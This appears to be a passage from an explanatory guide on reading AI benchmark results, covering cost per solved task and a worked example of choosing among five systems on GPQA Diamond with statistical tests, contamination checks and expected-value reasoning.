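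Counting only tasks that a system passes five times out of five can also make a gap look more significant than it is. If each system has the same success rate on every task, rates of 95% and 99% become 77% and 95% under this rule. The gap grows from 4 points to 18, but the noise grows in proportion, so on a 200-task test the gap is about 5.3 standard errors by either measure.

When systems are tied on quality, an overseer may choose between them by cost per solved task, which is the cost of a run divided by the pass rate. A system that costs $2 a run and passes 96% of the time costs $2.08 per solved task, and one that costs $0.50 and passes 93% of the time costs $0.54. This measure leaves out the harm from failures. If each failure costs the buyer F dollars, the expected costs per task are 2 + 0.04F and 0.50 + 0.07F dollars, so the more expensive system is better only if a failure costs more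 than $50.

Dong and colleagues found that cost separated four of five neighbouring pairs of agents that were tied on pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A model's price per unit of text is a poor guide to the cost of a run. Among the tied agents whose runs they could price, the agent with the cheapest runs used the most expensive model. They also advise against merging cost and quality into one score, because the result depends almost entirely on the exchange rate between the two. On ALE-Bench, changing that rate from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

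### Choosing among the five systems

The company that wants drafts of answers to science questions can now choose among the five systems that score between 93% and 96% on GPQA Diamond. It should first state what it is deciding and what a mistake costs. Suppose it has 100,000 questions a year, a chemist checks every answer, and correcting a wrong one costs $5. The 2.3-point gap between the first and last systems is then worth $11,500 a year. If the company wanted a coding agent instead, it should start from Terminal-Bench 4.0 rather than GPQA Diamond.

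The next step is to find the highest score a system could get by answering every question correctly, which is below 100% if some answer keys are wrong. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the five systems between them fail at most 53, so an expert could read every failure. Suppose six of the answer keys are wrong and every system fails those questions. Removing them would lower Astra's error rate from 4.0% to 1.0% and Claude Opus 5's from 6.3% to 3.4%. The gap between the two would stay at about 2.4 points, so the correction hardly affects this choice, though it would matter a great deal if the company were deciding whether it still needed the chemist.

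The company should then test whether the scores separate the systems. The gap between first and last is about one standard error, so all five belong in one tier based on the published percentages. Item-by-item results would not establish the order either. Even if Opus 5 failed every question that Astra failed, it would have failed only about five more, and five disagreements in one direction give a p-value of 0.06.

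GPQA's questions have existed since 2023, so all five systems could have seen them in training. To check for this, the company can test the systems on questions that its chemists have answered recently and never published. If every system scores lower on these than on GPQA by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but the company would have to make more corrections than it had planned for. If only one system scores lower, the company would have reason to distrust that system's GPQA score. The company can also read a sample of correct answers to see whether a system reached them by valid reasoning.

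Part of the leader's lead is probably luck, so the company should also adjust for selection. The five scores average 94.7% and have a variance of 1.0, while the noise in a test of this length has a variance of about 2.6. By themselves, these figures give no evidence that the systems differ. But the systems answered the same questions, which reduces the noise in the differences between their scores, and five scores are too few to measure the variance well. If the company assumes that the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, it should give each score a weight of 0.28. Astra's expected lead over the last two systems then shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.65, worth about $3,200 a year, or 3 cents a question.

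If another system costs at least 3 cents less per question than Astra, the company should choose the cheaper one. If all five cost the same, it should choose Astra, unless a further test is worth paying for. Under the same assumptions, knowing for certain which system was best would improve the choice by about 0.66 points on average, which is worth about $3,300 a year. A test that costs more than this would have to inform the choice for several years or several decisions to be worthwhile.

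If nobody checked the answers and each mistake cost $500, the same knowledge would be worth about $330,000 a year, and the company should pay for a better test. Adding more questions like GPQA's would be slow, because confirming a 1-point difference near 95% accuracy takes about 4,000 of them if each system answers a different set. The company would probably learn more by choosing hard questions from its own work so that the systems fail a good share of them, running each question several times, and having an expert read the failures.
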